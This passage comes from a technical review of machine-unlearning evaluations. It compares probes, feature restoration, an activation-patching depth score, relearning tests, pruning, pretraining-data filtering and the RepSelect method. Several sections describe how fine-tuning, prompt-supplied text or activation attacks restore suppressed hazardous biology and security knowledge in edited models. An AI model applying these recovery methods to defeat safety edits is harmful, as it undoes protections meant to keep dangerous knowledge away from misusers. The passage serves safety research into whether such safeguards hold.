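The probe loss is averaged over several chosen layers and rises as the probes get worse. The training objective subtracts this loss, so minimising the objective trains the model to make the probes less accurate. The forget loss is negative preference optimization (NPO).

The TOFU score was the percentage of generated answers that implied the correct one. The unedited 1-billion-weight Llama scored only 26.7, which left little room for a reduction. NPO lowered the score to 18.6, RMU to 17.4 and PARS to 13.0. With 64 answers sampled per question and only the best counted, PARS lowered the score from 84.3 to 73.7, a relative drop of about 13%.

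The paper's summary claims perfect forgetting on TOFU and an 82.7% reduction in the score over 64 samples, but its tables do not support these claims. The improvements it claims in relearning tests on MUSE-News are nearly twice those in the tables. PARS did better than the other methods on several measures, but by much less than the summary suggests. It also added two hours of training on each benchmark. The model learns to defeat one kind of probe, so another kind might still succeed, as happened with linear and generative probes on RMU.

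### Putting forgotten features back

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the edited model could use it. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether it could by restoring features inside image classifiers. They started with a network trained on a large image collection, fine-tuned it to recognise ten classes, and applied 12 unlearning methods to make it forget one class, which was birds in the CIFAR-10 dataset.

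They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were active mainly on birds. Deleting 20 of these from the original network reduced its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points, depending on the layer, and changed accuracy on other classes by less than one point. To test an edited network, they showed the same picture to both networks and changed the strength of each bird feature in the edited one:

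new strength = *f*ₑ + 10(*f*ₒ − *f*ₑ)

where *f*ₒ is the strength in the original network and *f*ₑ the strength in the edited one. The later layers of the edited network then classified the result. The table shows accuracy on birds. RandomLabel trains the network on the forgotten pictures with random labels, and EU-K resets some of the layers. "Retraining" means fine-tuning the pretrained network again on only the other nine classes.

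| Method | Before restoration | Layer 8 restored | Layer 9 restored | Layer 10 restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandomLabel | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SCRUB | 6.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Retraining | 0.0 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| EU-K | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most of the methods suppress features without deleting them. They advise editors to find the layers where information about a class is concentrated and change those layers directly, for example by resetting them or weakening selected weights. They also recommend restoration tests at several layers, and want these to be mandatory where privacy is critical.

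The retraining result raises a problem with the test. Jang and colleagues attribute it to useful features the network learned in pretraining, before anyone chose a forget set. That is plausible, since the retrained network was never free of knowledge about birds. But the restoration may itself supply the missing information. If a feature has strength 5 in the original network and 1 in the edited one, the formula sets it to 41, more than eight times its original strength. If that feature means "bird" in the original network, such a strong signal could push the edited network towards that answer regardless of what it had retained.

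A low score is also ambiguous. For one method, Bad-T, restoration at each of the three layers reduced accuracy on birds from 9.5% to below 1%, so the intervention can disrupt a network that still recognises some birds. EU-K's score of 0% may mean that the new layers cannot use the old features, rather than that the features are gone. Useful controls would be a network never trained on birds and a measure of how often restoration makes a network classify other images as birds. Jang and colleagues report accuracy only for the forgotten class.

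### How the Unlearning Depth Score works

Lee and colleagues' own test, the Unlearning Depth Score, uses activation patching between models to estimate how far an edit has gone towards true removal. It runs the same question and correct answer through a retain-only model, the edited model and the full model, which has learned about every author in TOFU.

1. Run the full model and record the log-probability it gives to each token of the fact in the answer, such as a person's name.
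2. Run it again, but at one layer, insert the retain-only model's activations at the positions from which the full model predicts those tokens. The average fall in log-probability is the layer's baseline loss.
3. Repeat this at every layer, and keep only the layers whose baseline loss is above 0.05.
4. At each of those layers, insert the edited model's activations instead and measure the loss again.
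5. Divide each layer's new loss by its baseline loss. Count a negative result as 0 and a result above 1 as 1.
6. Average the results, weighting each layer by its baseline loss.

A large baseline loss means the full model has information at that layer which the retain-only model lacks. The edited model's activations should cause the same loss if it has lost this information, and almost none if it still has it.

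Suppose that two layers pass the threshold:

| Layer | Baseline loss | Loss with edited model's activations | Share erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 14 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The score for this fact is

(1.0 × 0.2 + 3.0 × 0.5) / (1.0 + 3.0) = 1.7/4.0 = 0.425

so the edit has gone a little over two fifths of the way to the retain-only model. An unweighted average would be 0.35, but layer 14 counts for more because it holds more of the forgotten information. The score for the whole edit is the average over all the facts.

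### What the depth score found

Lee and colleagues first tried the score on models that had learned only some of the forgotten authors. A 1-billion-weight Llama that had never seen half of them scored 0.496, and an 8-billion-weight one scored 0.455, both close to the ideal 0.5.

They then compared 20 ways of measuring unlearning on 60 further models, half of which had learned about the authors to be forgotten. Given one random model from each half, the depth score ranks the two correctly 97.1% of the time (an AUC of 0.971). A score of 0.77 separated the halves best. TOFU's truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers and needs no access to activations, came close, with an AUC of 0.947. However, these models had been trained with or without the data, not edited to forget it, so the comparison doesn't directly test whether a measure can detect knowledge that an edit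 has hidden.

A separate experiment on 150 models edited with eight methods tested whether each measure stayed stable when the researchers stored the weights at lower precision or briefly trained the models on the forgotten facts. The depth score was the most stable overall.

Lee and colleagues also chose settings for each method without using the depth score, picking those that best balanced forgetting, privacy and general ability. With these settings, RMU had a depth score of 0.667 and NPO had 0.619, both below 0.77, which only two of the eight methods reached. These scores depend on the settings, though. When Lee and colleagues included the depth score in the selection, they chose a higher learning rate for NPO, which raised its score by 0.199 and would put it above 0.77.

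Patching can disagree with reading the activations directly. Lee and colleagues trained a model with DPO to reply "I don't know", then looked for the forgotten answer "historical fiction". Reading the activations with the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801, with the answer apparently gone from the middle layers. Patching gave a score of only 0.209. The edit had apparently shifted the activations into a form that could not be decoded directly with the output table but that later layers could still use.

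Another edit that taught the model to refuse changed some facts much more deeply than others. It scored 0.624 on yes-or-no answers, but below 0.05 on names, book titles and biographical details. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because "I don't know" acts as a denial of a yes-or-no answer, but not of a person's name. There were only 21 yes-or-no questions, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

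### What a high or low depth score means

A low depth score is strong evidence that information remains, because the full model can turn the edited model's activations into the right answer. This test avoids one weakness of trained probes, since the full model's later layers receive no new training. Those layers already contain the targeted facts, but they also contain them in the baseline run, so the comparison largely cancels this advantage.

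A high score is weaker evidence of removal. It shows that the full model cannot use the edited model's activations, which could also happen if the edit had scrambled them and left the facts in the weights. This may account for part of RMU's 0.667. Patching also affects only the positions from which the model predicts the answer. The activations at the author's name still come from the full model, and its attention layers can retrieve the fact from there. This probably explains why patching the earliest layers often causes too little loss for those layers to count. It also makes the score poor evidence of the stage at which a model looks up a fact.

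Because the depth score is capped at 1, an edit that goes too far could still get a perfect score. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) found that gradient ascent and NPO made the forgotten text far less likely than it is under a retrained model. At equal levels of forgetting, these two methods ended up about twice as far from the retrained model as methods designed to restore the model's earlier predictions.

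The evidence for the score also comes entirely from TOFU's inserted facts, for which a retain-only model takes little compute to train. A retain-only model for Harry Potter would require pretraining a new Llama 2. Lee and colleagues offer a shortcut that needs no retain-only model and averages the losses from the edited model's activations. It ranked their 150 models in almost the same order as the full score did (a correlation of 0.994). Researchers could use it to judge which of two Harry Potter edits goes deeper, but not whether either goes deep enough.

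### When a feature is hidden and when it weakens

Samanta and colleagues tested LEACE on small networks in which the contribution of every feature is known, whereas in a large model nobody knows exactly which numbers carry a concept. In each network, an encoder compresses 16 features into four numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the features from those numbers. Samanta and colleagues trained the networks to stop outputting feature B while still outputting the others.

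The output for B is a weighted sum of the four numbers plus a constant called a bias, and the network replaces any negative total with zero. Suppose the total is −0.2 when B is present and −0.8 when it is absent. Both become zero, so the output is the same in either case. Raising the bias by 0.5 changes the totals to 0.3 and −0.3. Only the second becomes zero, so the output again differs between the two cases.

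This happened in 100 networks where Samanta and colleagues had placed features A and B in opposite directions and kept the encoder fixed. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that an input with B gets a higher output than one without it. After suppression, the average AUROC was 0.505, about the same as guessing. Restoring the single bias to its earlier value raised it to 0.815. Recovery was incomplete, as the restored networks detected 35.5% of inputs with B at a threshold that gave false alarms on about 1% of inputs without it.

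Another intervention shows why a test needs inputs without the forgotten feature. Samanta and colleagues took the absolute value of negative results instead of replacing them with zero. The output for B increased, which might look like recovery, but the output responded more strongly to A than to B, so AUROC fell to 0.159. Jang and colleagues' restoration test did not check for this kind of error.

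The results changed when the encoder could also learn during suppression. The table compares 30 networks trained in both ways, starting with A and B in opposite directions. The last four rows give AUROC. Boosted trees are nonlinear predictors, used here as a probe on the four compressed numbers.

| Measure | Encoder fixed | Encoder trained |
|---|---|---|
| Size of B's contribution | 0.200 | 0.002 |
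| Output after restoring the bias | 0.820 | 0.501 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| Boosted trees | 0.931 | 0.722 |
| Boosted trees, with added noise | 0.915 | 0.502 |

With a fixed encoder, suppression hid a signal that was still at full strength. When the encoder was trained, the signal shrank by about 99%, and restoring the bias no longer helped. The same training objective can therefore either hide a signal or weaken it, depending on which weights the training can change.

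B's contribution weakened even without the penalty on B's output. Samanta and colleagues took the networks with suppressed outputs, let the encoder learn, and trained only the 15 other outputs. The size of B's contribution fell from 0.200 to about 0.003. When they repeated the training with B absent from every input, the size stayed at exactly 0.200.

They explain this with a theorem about interference. Let *v* be B's contribution to the compressed numbers, σ² the variance of B, *n* the number of features, and *H* a matrix that describes how strongly the retained outputs respond to *v*. Under simplifying assumptions, B adds

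(σ²/*n*) *v*ᵀ*Hv*

to the loss on the retained outputs. If B is independent of the other features, it cannot help to predict them and only disturbs them. Doubling the length of *v* quadruples the cost, so training shrinks *v*, except along directions that no retained output responds to.

Some of the weakened signal remained. The linear probe performed almost at chance, but boosted trees reached 0.722 by using small nonlinear traces. Adding noise equal to 10% of the original size of the compressed numbers reduced the trees' score to chance. A tester who used only the bias, the linear probe or the noisy inputs might have concluded that B was gone.

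Unlike the features in this experiment, the concepts a language model learns are not independent of one another. Knowledge of Harry Potter helps a model predict text about British films and children's fiction, subjects it must still handle after the concept is removed. Training on those subjects could therefore preserve part of the concept instead of gradually removing it. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that correlated features may behave differently, and that their results do not establish how unlearning works in language models.

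## Tests by further training: whether the knowledge returns

A relearning test trains an edited model further before examining it, whereas probes and patching examine the model as it stands. The further training resembles what happens to models in use, because anyone who downloads a model can train it, and some companies let customers fine-tune models hosted on company servers.

### Why the training has to leave out the tested facts

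Suppose an edit has made a model unable to name Harry Potter's owl, and a tester then trains it on the sentence "Harry's owl is Hedwig". The model will answer correctly, but so would a model that had never encountered the books, after the same training. Some researchers have therefore measured how quickly an edited model relearns. Deeb and Roger object that this measure lacks a reliable baseline, because nobody knows how many training steps would show that the knowledge was gone.

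Their own test randomly splits all the facts the edit targets into two parts. The tester trains the edited model on one part and asks it about the other. The facts have to be independent, so that learning some of them does not help the model guess the rest. For example, knowing the name of Harry's owl does not help anyone guess the year the first novel came out. If training on the owl's name brings back the year, the year must still have been in the weights. Guo and colleagues used a similar split in their test on athletes.

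Suppose a model answered 65% of the test questions correctly before an edit, 30% after it, and 58% after training on other facts. The edit lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points, and the training restored 28 of them, or 80% of the loss.

Some of that may not be hidden knowledge. Training can also help a model that never knew the facts, for instance by teaching it the question format or what right answers tend to look like. If such a model rises from 25% to 29% with the same training, the tester should subtract those four points, which leaves 24/35, or about 69%. The relearning tests in PISCES and EMBER did not include a model that had never been taught the facts, so their results cannot be corrected in this way.

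### What came back in Deeb and Roger's experiments

Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts:

- **Years:** the dates of major events in the 20th century, such as Juan Carlos I becoming king of Spain in 1975.
- **MMLU:** exam questions sorted into ten subject areas with little overlap. The edit targeted five areas, and the other five served as the retain set.
- **WMDP:** 785 questions on biology and computer security, chosen so that no two seemed to rely on the same fact.
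- **Random birthdays:** invented people with random birth years, which the model first learned by fine-tuning.

For each set, they trained on four parts of 157 questions and tested on a fifth, then repeated the experiment with a different test part. They edited the model with plain statements, but retrained and tested it with multiple-choice questions.

Most of the experiments applied three kinds of edit to Llama 3 8B: RMU, GradDiff, and training on wrong answers, such as the statement that Juan Carlos became king in 1978. GradDiff makes the forget set less likely while training the model on the retain set. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each edit so that accuracy on the retained questions fell by no more than 5%.

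RMU and GradDiff substantially lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. After retraining, accuracy on the three sets of pretrained facts returned almost to its original level for every method. Deeb and Roger conclude that the edits had hidden most of the information instead of removing it.

They summarise this as a recovery rate of at least 88%. The rate is the edited model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, not the share of lost points regained. If the original model in the example above rose from 65% to 66%, the recovery rate would be 58/66, or 88%. This measure overstates recovery, because a model that had lost all the knowledge and guessed at 25% would still have a rate of 25/66, or 38%, but 88% is far above that.

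On the dates, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retained questions fell to 25%, yet retraining still brought back most of the forgotten facts. The need to protect other abilities is therefore not the main reason the knowledge survives. They also retrained the version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had edited with RMU and published, and it regained most of its lost accuracy on WMDP.

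### Why inserted facts gave a different result

The random birthdays were harder to recover. The recovery rate was below 35% after GradDiff or training on wrong answers, but it was still high after RMU.

Deeb and Roger could also compare the edited models with one that had never learned the birthdays, which is not possible with pretrained facts. After the same retraining, that model scored at most 31.2%. This was the best result from several training settings, so chance could account for much of the gap between it and the 25% expected from guessing. The original model presumably knew nearly all the birthdays after fine-tuning. If so, a recovery rate below 35% is close to what a never-taught model would achieve, and two of the three edits may have removed most of the inserted facts.

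Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which an edit can reverse. Their view agrees with the results of Chew and colleagues and is another reason for caution about tests that use inserted facts, such as TOFU. But the evidence comes from only one set of inserted facts, and RMU failed to remove even those.

In an earlier version of the experiment, retraining recovered the information after every edit. The list of invented people in that version contained a few duplicate names with different birthdays. After a peer reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for the GradDiff and wrong-answer edits. A few flawed facts can evidently change the conclusion of a relearning test.

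### What the test can miss

A model might suppress facts through a general mechanism, such as one that blocks all birthdays, or it might suppress each person's birthday separately. Training on some birthdays should undo a general mechanism, but it might leave the others suppressed if each is suppressed separately.

To see whether the test still worked in the harder case, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew contained suppressed facts. They taught it random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress some birthdays while keeping others. The suppressed birthdays had to remain in the first half, because the edit could not change those layers.

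Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, compared with 82% on the retained ones. Retraining on some of the suppressed birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%, which restored about three quarters of the loss. The test can therefore detect fairly selective hiding, though Deeb and Roger caution that this artificial case may not represent ordinary edits. If an edit hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not bring back the others.

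The requirement for independent facts also limits what the test can cover. Deeb and Roger note that the test cannot easily measure the loss of a skill such as programming. It is also hard to apply to a concept like Harry Potter, because the facts about it are linked. A model that relearns that Ron is at Hogwarts has a good chance of guessing where his friend Harry goes to school. A tester would have to use isolated details, and could say less about the concept as a whole.

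### Where a pruned concept reappears

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested whether deleting the parts of a network that respond to a concept is more final than training the network to suppress it. They fine-tuned three small language models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, to label the names of people, places and organisations in a text, then deleted half the neurons. A neuron here is a single position in a layer's list of numbers.

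They ranked all the neurons by the difference between their average responses to place names and to other words. Then they set the weights of the top half to zero and trained the model on the labelling task again. The table gives the F1 score for names of all kinds. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of names it finds, and a perfect score is 1. A "pass" is one run through the training data.

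| Model | Neurons deleted | Before | After deletion | After 2 passes | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Place names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2 | Place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2 | Random | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all its ability and regained it within two passes of further training. In DistilGPT2, deleting the neurons that responded most to place names did less damage than deleting the same number at random, so ranking neurons by their response may not have found the ones that mattered most to that model.

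In DistilBERT, the relearned concept appeared earlier in the network. Before the deletion, the last layer contained 22% of the neurons that responded strongly to place names, more than any other layer. After retraining, it contained 9%, and layer 4, two layers earlier, had the most, at 20%. In GPT-2, these neurons ended up spread fairly evenly over the layers.

The figures for DistilGPT2 are less reliable because two of the paper's tables disagree. In one, the last layer of the unpruned model has 26% of these neurons, and in the other it has 7%. The tables would roughly agree if one had its columns in the wrong order. In that case, the concept may have moved into the last layer, not out of it as the paper reports.

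Lo and colleagues suggest that some of the surviving neurons were primed to take over because they already responded to related words. One neuron in DistilBERT initially responded most strongly to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After retraining, it also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian". They add that the link between a neuron's old and new roles is only a tendency.

The retraining used the same labelling task, with place names marked, so it taught the concept again. The experiment shows that after the neurons holding a concept are deleted, a network can quickly rebuild it in other neurons. It does not show that the concept survived the deletion, because Lo and colleagues did not measure how fast a similar network would learn to label places for the first time.

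### Ordinary fine-tuning after an edit

Most people who fine-tune a model do so for reasons unrelated to what an earlier edit removed, such as teaching it a publisher's house style. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether edits survive this kind of fine-tuning. It compared RMU and ELM with its own method, K-FADE, which finds an edit by calculating how each change to the weights would affect retained text.

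Let δ be a small change to the weights. The resulting change in the model's predictions on the retain set is approximately

½ δᵀ*G*δ

where the matrix *G* measures how sensitive those predictions are to the weights. Let *g* be the direction in the space of weights that makes the forget set less likely fastest. The step that does most to suppress the forget set for a given disturbance of the retain set is proportional to

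*G*⁻¹*g*

Suppose a model has two weights that matter equally for the forget set, so *g* = (1, 1). Its retained predictions are 100 times as sensitive to the first weight as to the second, so *G* has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then *G*⁻¹*g* = (0.01, 1), and almost all the change goes to the second weight. This step disturbs the retained predictions by ½(100 × 0.01² + 1), or about 0.5. Suppressing the forget set as much by changing both weights equally would disturb them by about 12.9. A real model's *G* is far too large to store, so K-FADE uses an approximation.

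On Zephyr-7B, K-FADE suppressed hazardous knowledge about as well as RMU and ELM, and the edited model scored 30.1% on WMDP biology and 27.7% on computer security. K-FADE changed the model less on unrelated material. McKinney and colleagues compared the edited and original models' predictions on 30,000 ordinary instructions using KL divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. The average per token was 0.029 for K-FADE, 0.053 for RMU and 0.067 for ELM. On TOFU, a single K-FADE step for 20 authors gave a *p*-value of 0.85 in the comparison with a retain-only model, while the best competing method gave 0.02.

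None of the edits lasted through further training. McKinney and colleagues trained each edited model for only 200 steps, or 1,600 examples, on one of three kinds of text: Wikipedia articles, harmless biology papers, or a small part of the WMDP forget set. Nearly all the lost accuracy on WMDP biology returned. The models edited with RMU and ELM regained their original scores even after training on Wikipedia. K-FADE held up better when the training text was Wikipedia, but not when it was biology papers.

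The Wikipedia result is the best evidence here that the knowledge had remained in the weights, because 1,600 passages from an encyclopaedia could hardly teach a model expert virology. Training on part of the forget set might have taught the model some of the answers, and the biology papers might have helped a little. The Wikipedia result also means that a customer could undo the edit by accident by training the model further.

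McKinney and colleagues propose that a company should save the edit and apply it again after fine-tuning:

new weights = fine-tuned weights + (edited weights − original weights)

If the edit lowered a weight from 1.0 to 0.7, the saved change is −0.3. If that weight is 0.9 in the fine-tuned model, reapplying the edit makes it 0.6. Reapplying the edit takes almost no compute. It lowered the biology score again even in models that had trained on part of the forget set, and it worked much better for K-FADE than for RMU or ELM.

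This could help a company that controls the weights and lets customers fine-tune its models, because it can add the saved change to each new version before making it available. It doesn't help with open weights, because whoever fine-tunes the model can leave the edit off. Adding the change again would also be unnecessary if the original edit had removed the knowledge.

### Models that never learned the material

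Most of these tests lack a comparison with a model that never acquired the knowledge in pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such models by filtering the training data first. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more scientific text and exercises.

The filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from the papers in the WMDP biology forget set and a second check narrowed down. The strict version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the last. A looser version passed the flagged documents in the last stage to a trained classifier, which let about half of them through. On a set of labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of those it was meant to catch,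 but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of general ability in the filtered models. The table gives their accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. "Guessable" questions are the 405 that three other language models all answered correctly when shown only the answer options.

| Training data | All questions | Guessable | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
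| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strict filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Looser filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

These scores call into question the usual target of 25%. Models that had seen almost none of the relevant papers still answered about 40% of the questions correctly. Some of that accuracy may come from general biology or from documents that the filter missed, but much of it probably comes from clues in the options, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. When O'Brien and colleagues had the models rate each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

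RMU and ELM reduce Zephyr-7B's score to about 30%. The comparison is rough because Zephyr is a different model, but a score that far below 40% suggests that these edits also stop a model from using clues that a model without the knowledge could use. They overshoot the retain-only standard in that respect, but further training shows that they fall short of it in other respects.

The guessable questions also affect how to read relearning tests. O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by adjusting their activations. The attack raised multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but failed when the models could not see the options. The researchers suspect that it taught the models a general way of guessing. Similar guessing could explain part of the recovery that Deeb and Roger found on WMDP. Their result on historical dates is less open to this doubt, because the options are four nearby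 years, which offer few clues.

### How much training the filtered models withstood

For the main test, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on the papers in the WMDP biology forget set, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Some of the WMDP questions come from those papers, so this training, unlike Deeb and Roger's, taught the missing material directly. The experiment therefore measured how well the models resisted learning it.

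The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout this training. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a method similar to RMU. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text are at right angles to the original ones. They estimated that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as the best existing protections of this kind.

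When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on harmless Wikipedia text instead of the biology papers, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, as RMU and ELM had in the experiments by McKinney and colleagues. The filtered models' scores did not change. We would expect this if the edited models had knowledge to recover and the filtered models did not.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more at little extra cost. They think suitable training text would be harder to obtain, since WMDP and its data cost more than $200,000 to produce and are only a fairly harmless stand-in for hazardous material. They also note that other attacks might succeed where theirs failed.

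Teaching the models false information did not add to the protection. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to rewrite the forget set with errors, then mixed the result into the last stage of training. The filtered models may have become slightly slower to learn the real material, but their WMDP scores often rose, possibly because the false papers made them more familiar with the vocabulary of the questions.

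### When the information is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the summary, as expected of models that are merely ignorant of a subject.

Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the summary. By the retain-only standard, this counts against it as a form of removal. As a safeguard, however, it addresses a risk that filtering does not, because a filtered model connected to a search engine may find and use the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues point out, though, that a person who can search for the text may gain little from the model.

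Models with both protections resisted more kinds of attack than models with either one alone. None of the models resisted when O'Brien and colleagues combined further training with a summary in the prompt.

Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, but a developer has to do it before training begins. Earlier experiments with training data filtered to remove toxic text had mixed results, and some filtered models were easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without special knowledge.

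## Why knowledge returns, and edits designed to last

Further training can restore a concept if an edit has missed part of it. The EMBER paper suggests that knowledge returns because other methods overlook the token embeddings. Two papers from 2026 argue more generally that most edits act on the few directions in which activations vary most. On this account, such edits damage other abilities because the target shares those directions with ordinary text, and they are easy to reverse because later training acts mainly on the same directions. Both papers propose edits that avoid those directions. Other researchers have tried to make forgetting last by training a fresh network to copy the edited model's behaviour.

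### Facts that share a direction

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) show this sharing with simple facts in *RepSelect*. They computed Llama-3.2-1B's gradient for forgetting "The capital of France is Paris", which is the change to the weights that would make the model forget the sentence fastest. They compared it with the gradients for other sentences. The overlap with another fact about a capital reached 84%, so training the model to forget the Paris fact would also weaken its knowledge of other capitals. The overlap with facts such as "water contains hydrogen" was only 7% to 10%. The overlap with translations of the original sentence was about 50% for German and Spanish but much smaller for Russian and Portuguese.

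Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most. It subtracts the average activation and takes the direction with the greatest variance as the first component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the earlier ones. Suppose that subtracting the average from four activations leaves (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The variance is 8 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, so the first component, (1, 0), accounts for 8/8.5, or 94%, of the total.

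In a language model, a few dominant components account for a large share of the variance, and many minor components account for a little each. When Sondej and colleagues converted the dominant components for WMDP biology texts into words, they found general terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks", and sometimes "the" and "in". An edit that disturbs these components will affect far more than hazardous biology.

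### Which changes training reverses

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured how far relearning reverses an edit along each component. Let *h*ₒ be an activation in the original Llama-3.1-8B, *h*ᵤ the activation after the edit and *h*ᵣ the activation after relearning. For a component *v*, the recovery ratio is

((*h*ᵤ − *h*ᵣ)·*v*) / ((*h*ᵤ − *h*ₒ)·*v*)

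If an edit lowers the activation along *v* from 10 to 2 and relearning raises it to 9, relearning has reversed 7/8 of the change, a ratio of 0.875. Xiao and colleagues found that most edits changed the dominant components more than the minor ones, and that relearning often reversed more than 90% of the changes to the dominant components. Changes to the minor components lasted better.

They explain the difference with a theorem. Under simplifying assumptions, after *T* steps of relearning, the recovery ratio for a component with variance σ² is approximately

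1 − e^(−*c*σ²*T*)

where *c* is a constant. Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and another has a variance of 1. By the time the first has recovered 90%, the second has recovered only about 2%, and it would need 100 times as many steps to reach 90%.

The formula predicts that every component recovers eventually, so recovery is only delayed. Xiao and colleagues argue that minor components may never recover reliably in practice, because they encode details that differ from text to text, and the attacker's gradients for them tend to cancel out. The theorem assumes that training changes the network only slightly and that the attacker's texts vary along the same directions as the forget set. It covers only activations returning to their old values, but a model could also relearn a fact along new directions, much as pruned networks rebuilt place names in other neurons.

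Sondej and colleagues simulated an attacker by training Llama-3.1-8B for 50 steps on biology texts from the forget set. They measured how much of the weight change from this attack and from each unlearning method fell within the 50 most dominant components. The share was 34% for the attack, 33% to 41% for four older unlearning methods, and about 6% for RepSelect, their own method. On Qwen3.5-9B, the shares were 50% to 62% for the attack and the older methods and about 4% for RepSelect.

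These are shares of the change within the components they analysed, not of the whole change. They used 400 components in a similar analysis of a smaller Llama, so an even spread would have put 12.5% in the top 50. The attacker's training changes the dominant components disproportionately, but on Llama about two thirds of the measured change lies outside them.

### How RepSelect works

RepSelect computes an ordinary unlearning gradient, weakens its strongest directions and then makes a single change to the weights of the MLP layers:

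1. Train a temporary low-rank addition to the weights for one pass over the forget set. This brings out the unwanted knowledge or behaviour, so that the edit can target it.
2. With the addition active, run through the forget set again and add up the gradients that would make its texts less likely.
3. Discard the addition.
4. Find the strongest directions in each MLP matrix's total gradient, 512 by default.
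5. Weaken each of these directions in proportion to its strength.
6. Change the weights once, by a chosen multiple of the result.

The gradient of an MLP matrix is a sum of tables, one per token. Each table contains the product of every entry of the input activation *a* with every entry of a signal *g*, which measures how changing the matrix's output would affect the loss. RepSelect can therefore find dominant directions for both *a* and *g* by decomposing the total gradient. The decomposition gives each direction *v*ᵢ a singular value λᵢ, which measures its strength. On Llama, the 50 strongest input directions overlapped 65% with the 50 dominant components of the activations.

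The edit then weakens the *k* directions it has found:

*a*′ = *a* − ∑ (1 − λₘᵢₙ/λᵢ)(*a*·*v*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ

Here λₘᵢₙ is the smallest of the *k* singular values. If λᵢ is 10 and λₘᵢₙ is 1, the formula subtracts nine tenths of the component along *v*ᵢ, leaving one tenth. It does not change the component along the direction with the smallest singular value, or anything outside the *k* directions.

RepSelect does the same to *g*, so it weakens each direction twice. If a gradient has singular values of 10, 4 and 1, weakening the input side makes all three equal to 1. Weakening the output side then gives 0.1, 0.25 and 1, so the strongest direction in the original gradient has the least influence on the edit.

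A further theorem gives a reason to expect resistance to relearning. It assumes that an edit completely avoids the *k* strongest directions, and that an attacker's change to the weights is proportional to the original forget gradient. The share of the change that can interfere with the edit is then the sum of the squares of the remaining singular values, divided by the sum of all the squares. If the singular values are 10, 4 and 1 and the edit avoids the first two directions, the share is 1/117, or less than 1%. But an attacker starts from the edited model, whose gradient may differ from the original, and takes many steps. The assumption about the attacker's change is most accurate for a single small step.

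### What survived relearning

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They tried to remove knowledge of WMDP biology and WMDP computer security, and facts about ten famous people. They also tried to remove the tendencies towards sycophancy (flattering users and endorsing their views) and giving advice on how to abuse animals. They compared RepSelect with five older methods, including RMU, NPO and GradDiff.

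After each edit, the researchers trained the model for ten passes over related material that excluded the test items. They measured the average probability the model gave to each token of the correct answer or unwanted response, and recorded the worst result. Compared with the original model after the same training, RepSelect lowered this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best older method across all 15 combinations of model and target, with a median of 10 times.

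The table gives the results for WMDP biology on Llama, as percentages. The fine-tuning on other WMDP facts is the main test.

| Treatment of the edited model | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on other WMDP facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuning on biology web pages | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
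| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |

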